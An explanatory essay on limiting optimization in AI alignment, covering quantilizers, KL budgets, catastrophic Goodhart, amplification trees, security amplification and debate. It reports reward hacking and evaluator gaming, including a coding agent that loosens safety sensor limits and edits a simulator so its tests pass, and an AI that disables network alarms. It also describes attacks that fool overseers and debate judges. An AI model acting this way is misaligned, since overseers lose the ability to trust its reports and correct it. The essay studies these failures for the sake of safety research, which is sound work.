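Keeping the best of n candidates makes no answer more than n times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same cost guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer. It scores slightly lower, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies. The quantilizer's answer averages the 99.5th percentile of ordinary answers, while the best of 100 averages about the 99th, because 37% of the time none of the 100 candidates comes from the top 1%. The gap is small enough that best-of-n is a reasonable substitute.

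Developers of language models more often limit a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from a base model. For a process P it is

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)),

which is the average, over the answers P gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely P makes them. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* puts this measure and the quantilizer's cap in one family, with KL near one end and the logarithm of the largest single ratio at the other. A system that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the largest ratio is a quantilizer. If the penalty is on KL instead, the system gives each answer a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(U(a)/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. Nothing in that formula caps the ratio for an individual answer.

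The two limits are easy to confuse because a 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. A KL budget of ln 100 therefore sounds just as strict. But suppose a process gives fooling answers, whose base probability is p, with probability α, and otherwise behaves normally. Its divergence is

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

If p is one in a million and the total is ln 100, then α ≈ 0.38. The process can return a fooling answer 38% of the time and still stay within budget, because the average includes the other 62% of answers, on which it behaves normally.

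| Base probability of a fooling answer | Most that a 0.01-quantilizer allows | Most that a KL budget of ln 100 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 18% |

If fooling answers become a million times rarer, the quantilizer's figure falls by a factor of a million, but the KL figure falls only by about half because it depends on the logarithm of p.

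The number of candidates can also be a misleading measure of divergence. Researchers commonly use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which gives 3.6 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which a model has only two equally likely answers. Drawing more candidates can at most make the better answer certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

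### When a KL budget fails

Whether a process uses its KL budget on fooling answers depends on how much extra score they bring. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, using a close approximation of the formula above, α ln(α/p). They treated the score as true value plus an error and asked how quickly extreme scores become rare. As t grows, the probability of a score above t falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

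Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores have heavy tails, a process can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose that ordinary answers score above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A process that gives answers in that range one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the extreme scores come from the evaluator's errors, the score can rise without limit while the true value is no better than it would be without optimization, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

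When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving the answers. But independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator misjudges only middling answers. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores still go to middling answers.

They also tested two open-source reward models, which rate text, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. An adversarial search found a text that one model rated unusually highly, but the text was so improbable that outputting it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and add less than 0.03 to the reward. So the worst case doesn't seem to describe those models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

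A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so a fooling answer that scores a billion points is no more likely to be chosen than if it scored barely above the honest ones. Heavy tails can still make quantilizing pointless. Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues covers picking at random among answers that score above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the chosen answer falls back to that of an ordinary answer as the threshold rises. Reducing q below some point would then raise the bound on harm without any benefit.

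*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the damage grows with n when people know only the evaluator's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. Best-of-n can multiply this error by up to √n. If the error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 100 candidates may be overrated by 0.1 on average, and the best of 10,000 by the whole scale. A quantilizer can multiply the error by up to √(1/q).

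Huang and colleagues' remedy closely resembles a quantilizer. Their algorithm draws a set of answers from the language model and uses the scores to calculate a cut-off, λ. It then draws again and accepts answers at random, so that each answer's probability is multiplied by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β controls how cautious the algorithm is. Answers below the cut-off never get through, just as in a quantilizer. Above it, the multiplier rises in a straight line instead of staying flat, and its largest value is about the top possible score divided by β. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.01, no answer becomes more than about 100 times as likely, so Taylor's cost bound applies with 100 in place of 1/q. A KL penalty uses an exponential multiplier, which can be enormous for the highest scores.

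Huang and colleagues' algorithm also uses β to set the selection pressure independently of the amount of computation, whereas in best-of-n more computation always means stronger selection. Extra draws only make the algorithm's result more accurate, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as the computation grows.

Dai's suggestion was about training, which needs some way to build the cap into a model. The tree could quantilize when it produces its answers, and the model could learn to imitate them. Alternatively, training could penalize the largest ratio between the model's probability and the base probability among the answers it samples. This penalty applies only to sampled answers, and a batch of 1,000 will usually contain no example of something the model does once in 10,000 times. Another proposal is to train a second model to bet, at fixed odds, on whether an answer came from the trained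 model or from the base distribution. These bets have a positive expected return wherever the trained model has made an answer much too common, and training can then correct the excess.

### Good enough answers and early stopping

Satisficing, an older idea, means accepting any answer that passes some threshold. A quantilizer is a satisficer whose threshold is a percentile and which samples from the acceptable answers according to a trusted base distribution. The sampling matters because a plain satisficer could pass almost any threshold by building a maximizer and following its advice. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely do this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

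*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes a way of sampling from language models that comes close to satisficing. The method stops generating answers when another one is no longer worth the compute. It sets the threshold for a good answer at a percentile of the scores for each prompt, because reward models' score ranges vary widely between prompts. All answers above the threshold count as equally good, so once the method finds one, it has no reason to keep looking for a higher score.

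Early stopping limits how long training runs. In the earlier REINFORCE example, stopping before the flattering answer displaced the good one would have produced a good model. But the average rating rises throughout the run, so someone watching only the ratings would see no reason to stop.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalized the hope that a moderate amount of optimization is best. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent achieves little, good or bad, while a very capable one loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Under their assumptions, an objective that is safe to maximize fully would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people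 want. They also proved that however little information an objective contains, some choice of objective and some level of optimization pressure does better than no optimization, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The theorem does not give designers a way to find that level.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing is better than imitating or maximizing. Carey splits the true value of an action into the score U and a hidden part I that the designers failed to write down. Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations, meaning that a teacher may forget to mention a rule but mostly follows it, and then compares the worst result each strategy could produce.

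If the hidden part can be very bad but never good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. Suppose that ordinary answers score 50 on average, the top 10% score 70 and the top 1% score 80. The guaranteed values are then:

| Hidden cost of ordinary answers (k) | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.9 | 69 | 70 |
| 1 | 49 | 60 | −20 |
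| 3 | 47 | 40 | −220 |

The best q depends heavily on k, which designers can only estimate. When ordinary answers already have a noticeable hidden cost, plain imitation has the best guarantee.

If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either maximizing or imitating has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee, because ordinary behaviour may have large hidden benefits and large hidden harms that cancel out. A quantilizer with any q below 1 could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

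A node that answers a narrow question probably fits the first case best, because its answer can be much worse than it looks but is seldom much better. Nodes that answer open-ended research questions fit less well, because an evaluator may badly underrate an unfamiliar idea.

Carey also showed that some natural mixtures of imitation and optimization have no guarantee. For example, an agent might add each action's score to a measure of how human-like the action is, then take the action with the highest total. When there are very many possible actions, each one has a tiny base probability, so always choosing the same one multiplies its probability enormously. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its randomness.

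### Finding a safe base distribution

Every guarantee so far is relative to the base distribution. If 1 in 100 answers from that distribution is disastrous and these answers also score well, a 0.01-quantilizer may return a disaster every time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model, prompted to answer as a good person would, as the base distribution. The model may instead write as someone who merely believes they are good. Asking for a good and extremely capable person gets more useful answers but also more dangerous ones. Sampling many times reaches even rarer characters, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The post also finds the trade-off unattractive because a quantilizer needs about 1/q draws to gain log₂(1/q) bits of selection, and a bigger model might be a better use of the computation. A commenter replied that an unsafe base distribution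 was a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off, and that training a student model on the filtered answers might avoid repeating the sampling every time.

Strong selection can add little even when the evaluator is perfect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a bound for when answer quality is normally distributed. On average, the best of N draws beats the mean by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 3.0 for 100 draws and 5.3 for a million. On tasks of this kind, a node that stops at 100 draws instead of a million therefore gives up less quality than the 10,000-fold difference in draws suggests.

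In practice the base distribution is usually a model that has learned to imitate trusted people, and its behaviour can also differ from theirs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training teaches an imitator to give reasonable probability to things people do, but does little to stop it from giving a small probability to things they never do. A careful imitator should even give some probability to unseen behaviour in new situations, because what the person would do there is uncertain. If a person would never give a certain harmful answer but the imitator gives it once in 10,000 times, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the imitator can give it once in 100.

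Cohen and colleagues showed how an optimizer can exploit this room. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies and fixing a KL budget for the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The first few silences used nearly all of the budget, since the base model readily continues a simple pattern once it has begun. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations. A budget of 10 produced the same behaviour less reliably. That budget can make a behaviour certain even if it originally occurs in only roughly one in e¹⁰, or 22,000, conversations, but Cohen and colleagues doubted that a teacher would keep silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

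Their proposed solution is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to do something, so any limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, but the idea suits an amplification tree, where a node that declines to answer can pass the question to a human.

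### A maximizer with a few bits of output

One critic argued that quantilizers add nothing to the much older idea of letting a powerful AI send only very short messages. On this view, a q-quantilizer is about as good at reaching any goal as a perfect maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

To see why, suppose we draw a long, fixed list of answers at random from the base distribution. About one in 100 belongs to the top 1%, so the first few hundred almost certainly include one. A maximizer that can only name a position on this list needs a few more than seven bits to pick it out, and then it scores at least as well as the worst answer a 0.01-quantilizer would accept. Conversely, if every n-bit message has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some modest constant c, a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) must return the best such message or something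 that scores at least as well. The critic added that MIRI had already looked at restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

The argument is right that a quantilizing node, by choosing its answer, can steer whoever reads it by only a few bits more than an ordinary answer would. It is also right that a few bits can do harm if something powerful acts on them. If the node above will run any program that an answer names, the risk depends mainly on how often ordinary answers name a dangerous one.

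But the equivalence compares scores, and two systems with equal scores can differ in how much harm they do. It also needs a base distribution that gives every short message a fair chance, and a careful person's answers don't follow such a distribution. The three letters of a command such as "run" take about 14 bits, so a maximizer with 15 bits of output can send the command whenever that scores best. If a careful person would give this answer only once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 2^−15 returns it at most once in about 30,000. The quantilizing node's safety comes from the judgement in the base distribution, and the number of bits measures how much selection can weaken that safety. A tree with many nodes, or one that answers many questions, can apply this selection many times.

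## Allowing search and strengthening the evaluator

Christiano expects systems that search hard to outperform systems that limit their search, and he doubts that a safe method can succeed if it gives up much of that performance. He would therefore allow the search and strengthen the evaluator that scores the candidates. In 2016 he proposed making a weak but trustworthy agent very hard to fool, then using it as the reward function for an extensive search. He considered this one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of extensive search without compromising alignment.

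### A box that finds the best answer

*Aligning a toy model of optimization* (Christiano, 2019) reduces the problem to a magic box named Opt. Given a program U that scores every string of n bits, Opt returns the string with the highest score, using only n times as much computation as running U once. For n = 100, that is equivalent to 100 evaluations of U, whereas trying every string would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. No real algorithm can do this for every U. Opt is a stand-in for machine learning, which finds good settings for a model's parameters without trying them all.

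Anyone who owned the box could build a powerful and dangerous AI in three steps:

1. Collect data from many sensors, including one that carries a reward signal.
2. Use Opt to find a program M that predicts these data well.
3. Use Opt to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

Over a long period, π may gather money and influence because they help it earn reward. Christiano asked whether someone could build an AI that is just as good at gathering influence but leaves people in control of it. He wanted it to need at most a constant factor more resources than the dangerous one. The search takes little compute only with Opt, so a rival that never uses Opt cannot keep up. Wei Dai asked whether using Opt was therefore the only way to compete, and Christiano answered "Yes."

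Christiano hoped to use Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using all the information π contains. People could then ask π⁺ what to do. This requires an objective that rewards π⁺ for good answers, which he did not have. Amplification doesn't obviously provide one, because it trains a series of agents, each supervised by the previous one, and every agent needs another call to Opt, while the dangerous design needs only two calls. The series might still be practical if each agent were twice the size of its supervisor, since for a final agent of size n, the total size n + n/2 + n/4 + … never exceeds 2n.

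Real machine learning is more forgiving, because it improves a model in many small steps and the current model can help score the next step. Christiano imagined spending half of training on tasks that users care about and half on the subquestions that come up when the model evaluates answers. Dai pointed out that a step that improves the model's answers might make it a worse judge. Christiano agreed and added that the subquestions keep changing during training.

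The toy model's argument rules out safe systems that use no strong optimization at all, but it doesn't rule out Hubinger's plan, in which optimization only fits a model to the tree's answers. Developers who train a model to imitate a tree are also running a powerful optimization, and they could use Opt to find the best imitator. To reject Hubinger's plan, Christiano needs the further claim that a search for highly rated answers finds useful things that imitation misses.

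He does believe this. He told Dai that he couldn't see how a system trained only on examples would compete, unless reinforcement learning added nothing. Dai replied that people usually choose reinforcement learning because they have no demonstrations, because ratings are cheaper, or because they want to outdo the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply when an amplified tree could demonstrate answers at the level the model was supposed to reach. Saunders answered that, with limited computing power, finding an answer the tree approves of may be much easier than reproducing the tree's own answer.

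Opt could also help with safety. Before running a policy, its owner could search for any input on which the policy behaves badly, and refuse to run it if the search finds one. At worst, this system does nothing, which is better than doing harm. But U would have to be a program that recognizes bad behaviour, and one commenter doubted that anyone could write such a program for a model that is trying to deceive its testers. Christiano hoped to get most of that program from Opt as well, which again requires a trustworthy way of scoring the results.

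### Judging answers instead of writing them

Ought made a similar move in its experiments with human participants. Until March 2019, participants broke up a task and combined the pieces into an answer. Ought then switched to "factored evaluation", in which participants break up the job of judging answers that someone else supplies. For example, a participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer, rather than listing the nouns in a sentence.

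Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the switch. Some experts and models already produce good answers, so there is no need to rebuild their abilities from small steps. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. Trees that generate answers to interesting questions become enormous. And when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, ratings can show which imperfect copy is better, unlike the demonstration itself. Christiano's worry about trees that outgrow the model learning from them is a version of this last point.

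These are good reasons to think that approval-based amplification needs fewer resources and applies more widely, but they don't show that it is safe. Saunders thought it could be safe even at its optimum, but said he still needed to give a fuller argument for this.

Checking an action can also be harder than it looks. Suppose someone rewards an AI whenever their network appears not to have been attacked. A search over possible actions may find one that disables the alarms. To notice this, the evaluator has to know what the AI knows about its action, a requirement that Christiano calls informed oversight. Training can teach a model patterns that nobody has put into words, so an evaluator that reasons explicitly may miss some of them. If it rejected every action it didn't understand, it would also reject actions that work for reasons only the model has learned.

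### Making bad inputs hard to find

Extra copies of a node help against random lapses but not against an input that fools every copy. Christiano calls using copies to guard against random lapses reliability amplification. If three agents each fail independently one time in a million, a majority of them fails about three times in a trillion. Security amplification aims to make the inputs that fool every copy harder to find. It has to work without anyone knowing what those inputs are, because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders.

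Christiano measures security by the difficulty of finding a bad input. Suppose that one round of amplification makes finding one 1,000 times harder, and that a model can learn to behave like the more secure group. The next round can start from that model, so the difficulty multiplies again. If finding an attack takes 10⁸ attempts at the start, it would take 10¹⁷ after three rounds. The agents needn't become any cleverer. But this process removes only weaknesses that came from the humans, and the learning algorithm may add its own.

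To explain why a group might be harder to attack than its members, Christiano needed a measure of how complicated a question is. He imagined a careful person picking questions at random by any method that isn't malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that they pick question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in a billion picks has a complexity of about 30 bits. An equally rare attack has the same complexity, so k measures how long a random search would take to find it.

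Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity k_A. If the group can repeatedly split every question at least that complex until each piece is below k_A, no member ever sees an attack. An attacker must then find a more complex attack that works on the group as a whole.

This requires subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano's argument is that many different questions lead to the same subquestion. "When did this happen?" could come up while someone is working out whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. He assumes that half the time the person picks a question by first picking another question at random and then taking one of its N subquestions. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to subquestion Q′, then

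µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …)/(2N).

With N = 16, the sum is divided by 32. Suppose that each parent question has a complexity of 30 bits. If 32 of them lead to the same subquestion, it may still have a complexity of 30 bits, the same as each parent. With 1,024 parents, its complexity is at most 25 bits. In general, each subquestion must omit more than log₂ 32 = 5 bits about where it came from.

The weak point is a subquestion that reveals its parent question. If a node receives a long, strange text and asks a helper "Is this argument sound?" with the text attached, anyone who sees the subquestion can guess the original question. The node has removed almost none of the information it received, so an attack in the text reaches the helper intact. Any better definition of complexity would also have to deal with this case.

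### Nodes that never see the whole input

Christiano addresses this problem with meta-execution. Each node sees only a small piece of the input and pointers to pieces that other nodes hold. A node can ask questions about a pointer without looking at what it refers to.

One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, the node in charge of a sentence containing them sees only "a sentence with the list of words [x]". Other nodes each look at a single word and answer questions about it. The group combines their answers into a description such as "the assertion that [x] has property [y]", where [y] points to "does not have property [z]", and so on. The group can work out what the sentence means without any node reading the whole phrase.

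A node might still produce the phrase while thinking about the sentence. Christiano suggests having nodes vary their wording at random, so an attacker can't reliably steer them into any particular unusual phrase. Reliability amplification could then deal with the occasional accident.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge them. One node could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without reading all three in full, and another could check whether that way of judging makes sense. But an argument might be convincing at every level, with each explanation of why it convinced people also convincing. No number of rounds of checking would protect the group from such an argument. Christiano could not think of a plausible false argument of this kind, and wasn't sure that people should call an argument that survives so much scrutiny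 unreasonable.

He later wrote in a note added to his proposal that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear that "meta-execution on its own can't work".

Meta-execution limits how much of the input each node sees. A low-bandwidth overseer is restricted further. It sees only very short messages, including the replies to its subquestions, and passes longer texts along as pointers. The set of possible messages has to be small enough for people to be confident that it contains no attacks.

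Christiano roughly estimated how small that is. Someone who writes a test question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that testers who look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year of their work would then find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random questions. He concluded that people could test 10⁸ questions. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful person who already knew about the main dangers. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but did not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

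These numbers are guesses, but testers can work through 10⁸ messages. At a billion messages a second, 10³⁰ would take about 30 trillion years, so people would have to trust an argument about messages they had never tried. The restriction also deprives the overseer of skills that depend on seeing a whole input at once, such as translating a sentence. According to Dai, Christiano was for a time evenly split between low-bandwidth overseers and ones that can read freely.

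### Checking later candidates more carefully

Security amplification makes the evaluator stronger before the search begins. When Dai asked how an evaluator could remain reliable throughout a long search, Saunders suggested that it could also become stronger during the search by using more computing power to evaluate each successive candidate.

The arithmetic is encouraging. Let δ be the total risk that people will accept, and suppose that the k-th candidate has a chance of at most δ/(k(k+1)) of being bad and passing anyway. Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the terms cancel when added up, and the risk over the first K candidates is at most

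δ × (1 − 1/(K+1)).

This is always less than δ, however long the search runs.

Now suppose that the evaluator uses separate checks, and that a bad answer has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. It passes m checks with probability 2^−m, so candidate k needs log₂(k(k+1)/δ) checks, rounded up. With δ = 1%:

| Candidate | Largest allowed chance of wrongly passing | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
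| 1st | 1 in 200 | 8 |
| 1,000th | about 1 in 10⁸ | 27 |
| 1,000,000th | about 1 in 10¹⁴ | 47 |
| 1,000,000,000th | about 1 in 10²⁰ | 67 |

Doubling the length of the search adds only about two checks for the latest candidate. The guarantee holds even if every candidate is bad. Giving all of the first million candidates their full set of checks would take about 44 million checks, but most bad answers would fail one of the first few. If people knew in advance that the search would stop at a million candidates, 27 checks for each would be enough. The growing schedule uses more checks because it allows the search to continue indefinitely.

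Extra checks make the evaluator use a lot of compute. Christiano thought an evaluator that used ten times as much compute as the model would be practical if it rated fewer than a tenth of the model's outputs. That would require a training method that can learn from few ratings, and Dai asked whether such a method could compete with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A more serious problem is that real checks are not independent. If they all come from copies of one model, a text that exploits a flaw in that model will pass them all. Suppose one bad answer in a million exploits such a flaw. The chance that a bad answer passes 47 checks is then about one in a million instead of one in 140 trillion, and further checks barely reduce it. Among a million bad candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, the same as for the unprotected evaluator at the start. A search that learns from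 the scores will also move towards the shared flaw, because answers that exploit it are the only bad ones that keep scoring well.

Saunders noticed that his idea needs an assumption of this sort, namely that for every adversarial answer, there is some finite amount of computing power beyond which every evaluator rejects it. Even this isn't quite enough, because if an answer takes 100 checks to expose and appears as the 1,000th candidate, the evaluator will accept it after 27 checks. The evaluator has to get stronger faster than the search finds harder attacks, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that. Checks that work in different ways would help, such as a formal proof checker alongside a person, as would any form of security amplification that removes the shared flaws.

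Saunders's other hope, rejecting many good answers to avoid a bad one, is the idea behind the sceptical judge from earlier. Suppose five such judges must all accept an answer, and each passes half of honest answers and 1% of fooling ones. If their errors are independent, one honest answer in 32 survives, compared with one fooling answer in ten billion. The search then has to produce 32 times as many candidates, and on a hard question the best answer may be rare and look strange to all five judges. Saunders described both hopes as having "IOU status", meaning that he had not yet given an argument that they would work.

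### Debate

In debate, a second model argues against the first to expose flaws. Christiano tried a small version in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge may look at that pixel only then. After three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. The judge is a low-bandwidth overseer, since it learns almost nothing about the picture except through the debate.

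Ought's experiments on factored evaluation had a similar form. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the critic's review, which was always longer. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each disagreement about a reply went to a new judge with the same restrictions. The experts could lie about anything except quotations. One of the resulting trees ran for more than two months and involved 22 people without reaching an answer. Ought said in 2019 that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, it ended the experiments that year.

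The main theoretical objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number x that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that none contains a factor of x. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range. To say which, he would have to factor x, and neither of them can. If he guesses, Alice splits that range again, and he will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement and lose.

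The solution is to let Bob admit that he doesn't know. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she earns a reward only if she gets the direction right. Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q and she gains very little. After another such round, his estimate is off by about 1/q².

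Bob could abuse this by doubting everything, so the protocol works only for arguments that can tolerate some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors found and corrected it. For a debate with d levels, the corrected theorem gives an honest Alice with a suitable argument an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a suitable Bob, no Alice can earn more on average than

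(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power.

Honest arguments that depend on every detail also lose under this protocol. Like Saunders's sceptical judge, the protocol rejects some good answers to keep out bad ones. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. This would require knowing the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

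*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave Bob an explicit strategy instead. Suppose Alice defends a claim by saying that most of 99 published papers support it, and that 66 of them do. If most don't, then at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she is wrong about, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob could win at once by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive.

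The general rule gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per level, five levels and ρ = 4, the tree has about 9.5 billion endpoints, but Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024 in each debate. Over about 4,700 debates, he would have a 99% chance of catching it at least once.

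This guarantee holds for every question, while the prover-estimator result holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only be asked questions. When every step of an argument must be right, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of steps and Bob's method saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove such claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

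The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a circuit of s elementary operations can compute the answer, a judge can decide the debate by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits of it. For a billion operations that is 33 bits, which have about nine billion possible values. This is much closer to the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano considered safe than to the 10³⁰ that he didn't. But the result covers only what the judge reads, and 33 well-chosen bits of a formal transcript are not equivalent to a few words of English.

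All of these theorems assume that the human answers the smallest questions correctly. Security amplification makes nearly the same assumption, that the simplest questions contain no attacks. If a debater can find a short final statement that reliably misleads the judge, the protocol will lead the debate to that statement and reward whoever made it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems that future protocols have to solve.

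## Whether a limit on each node limits the whole tree

A rule that caps search inside each node is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but the aim is to limit the whole tree. Suppose each node may compare at most ten candidates. The top node asks ten helpers for a good plan, each helper asks ten more, and so on for six levels, until a million people at the bottom each write one ordinary plan. Every node above them passes on the best of the ten plans it receives. Each node follows the rule and applies only 3.3 bits of selection pressure. But if all the nodes judge plans by the same standard, the plan that reaches the top is the best of a million. If one plan in a million undeservedly gets the top score under that standard, the tree returns such a plan about 63% of the time, the same rate as a single node that read every plan itself.

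Designers could detect this tournament by counting candidates across the whole tree instead of inside each node. Counting works less well for other ways of spreading out a search, because they produce fewer candidates to count.

### Searches that nobody decides to run

For example, Christiano describes two questions that look harmless but together make up a search over plans. The first is what the user wants, and the second is what behaviour is best by those values. Under meta-execution, the node that asks the second question may hold only a pointer to the user's values, so it cannot tell whether they are described roughly or in detail, or whether the description contains a mistake that the search will exploit.

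Christiano concluded that the people in the tree need to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble and avoid steps that introduce them, which takes more than "being sensible". He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might already manage this, but he expected it to go well only because he expected researchers to understand the problem better first.

The question given to the tree can also contain a search. When Christiano invited criticism of his approach, one commenter pointed out that meta-execution is Turing complete, so it can run any program, as a chain of ordinary helpers can. One pointer can stand for a Turing machine's tape and another for the current position on it. A node asks one helper which symbol is at [position] on [tape], asks another which of the [rules] applies to that symbol, and passes on pointers to the updated tape and position. Each helper reads only one symbol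 or one rule. If the tape and rules come from a text that the tree is examining, whoever wrote the text decides what the tree computes.

The commenter accepted that a framework can be capable of running any program even if not every tree built in it does so. But computer systems often turn out to be Turing complete when nobody intended it. In an attack called return-oriented programming, the attacker cannot add code to the victim's program and can only influence which part of it runs next. The attacker can often still make the program compute anything by stringing together fragments of its existing code. The subquestions in a tree could be combined in the same way, even if each is harmless in its usual place.

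Limiting the number of calls helps only a little. A small tree cannot examine a million candidates, but an attacker can do the searching beforehand on other computers and send a short program that prints the result. William Saunders raised another concern. If designers accept that the tree can run any program and hope that malicious inputs are rare, hiding most of the input from each node makes the nodes safer but may make the whole tree less safe, because such inputs may be harder to notice.

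### People who cannot see what they are computing

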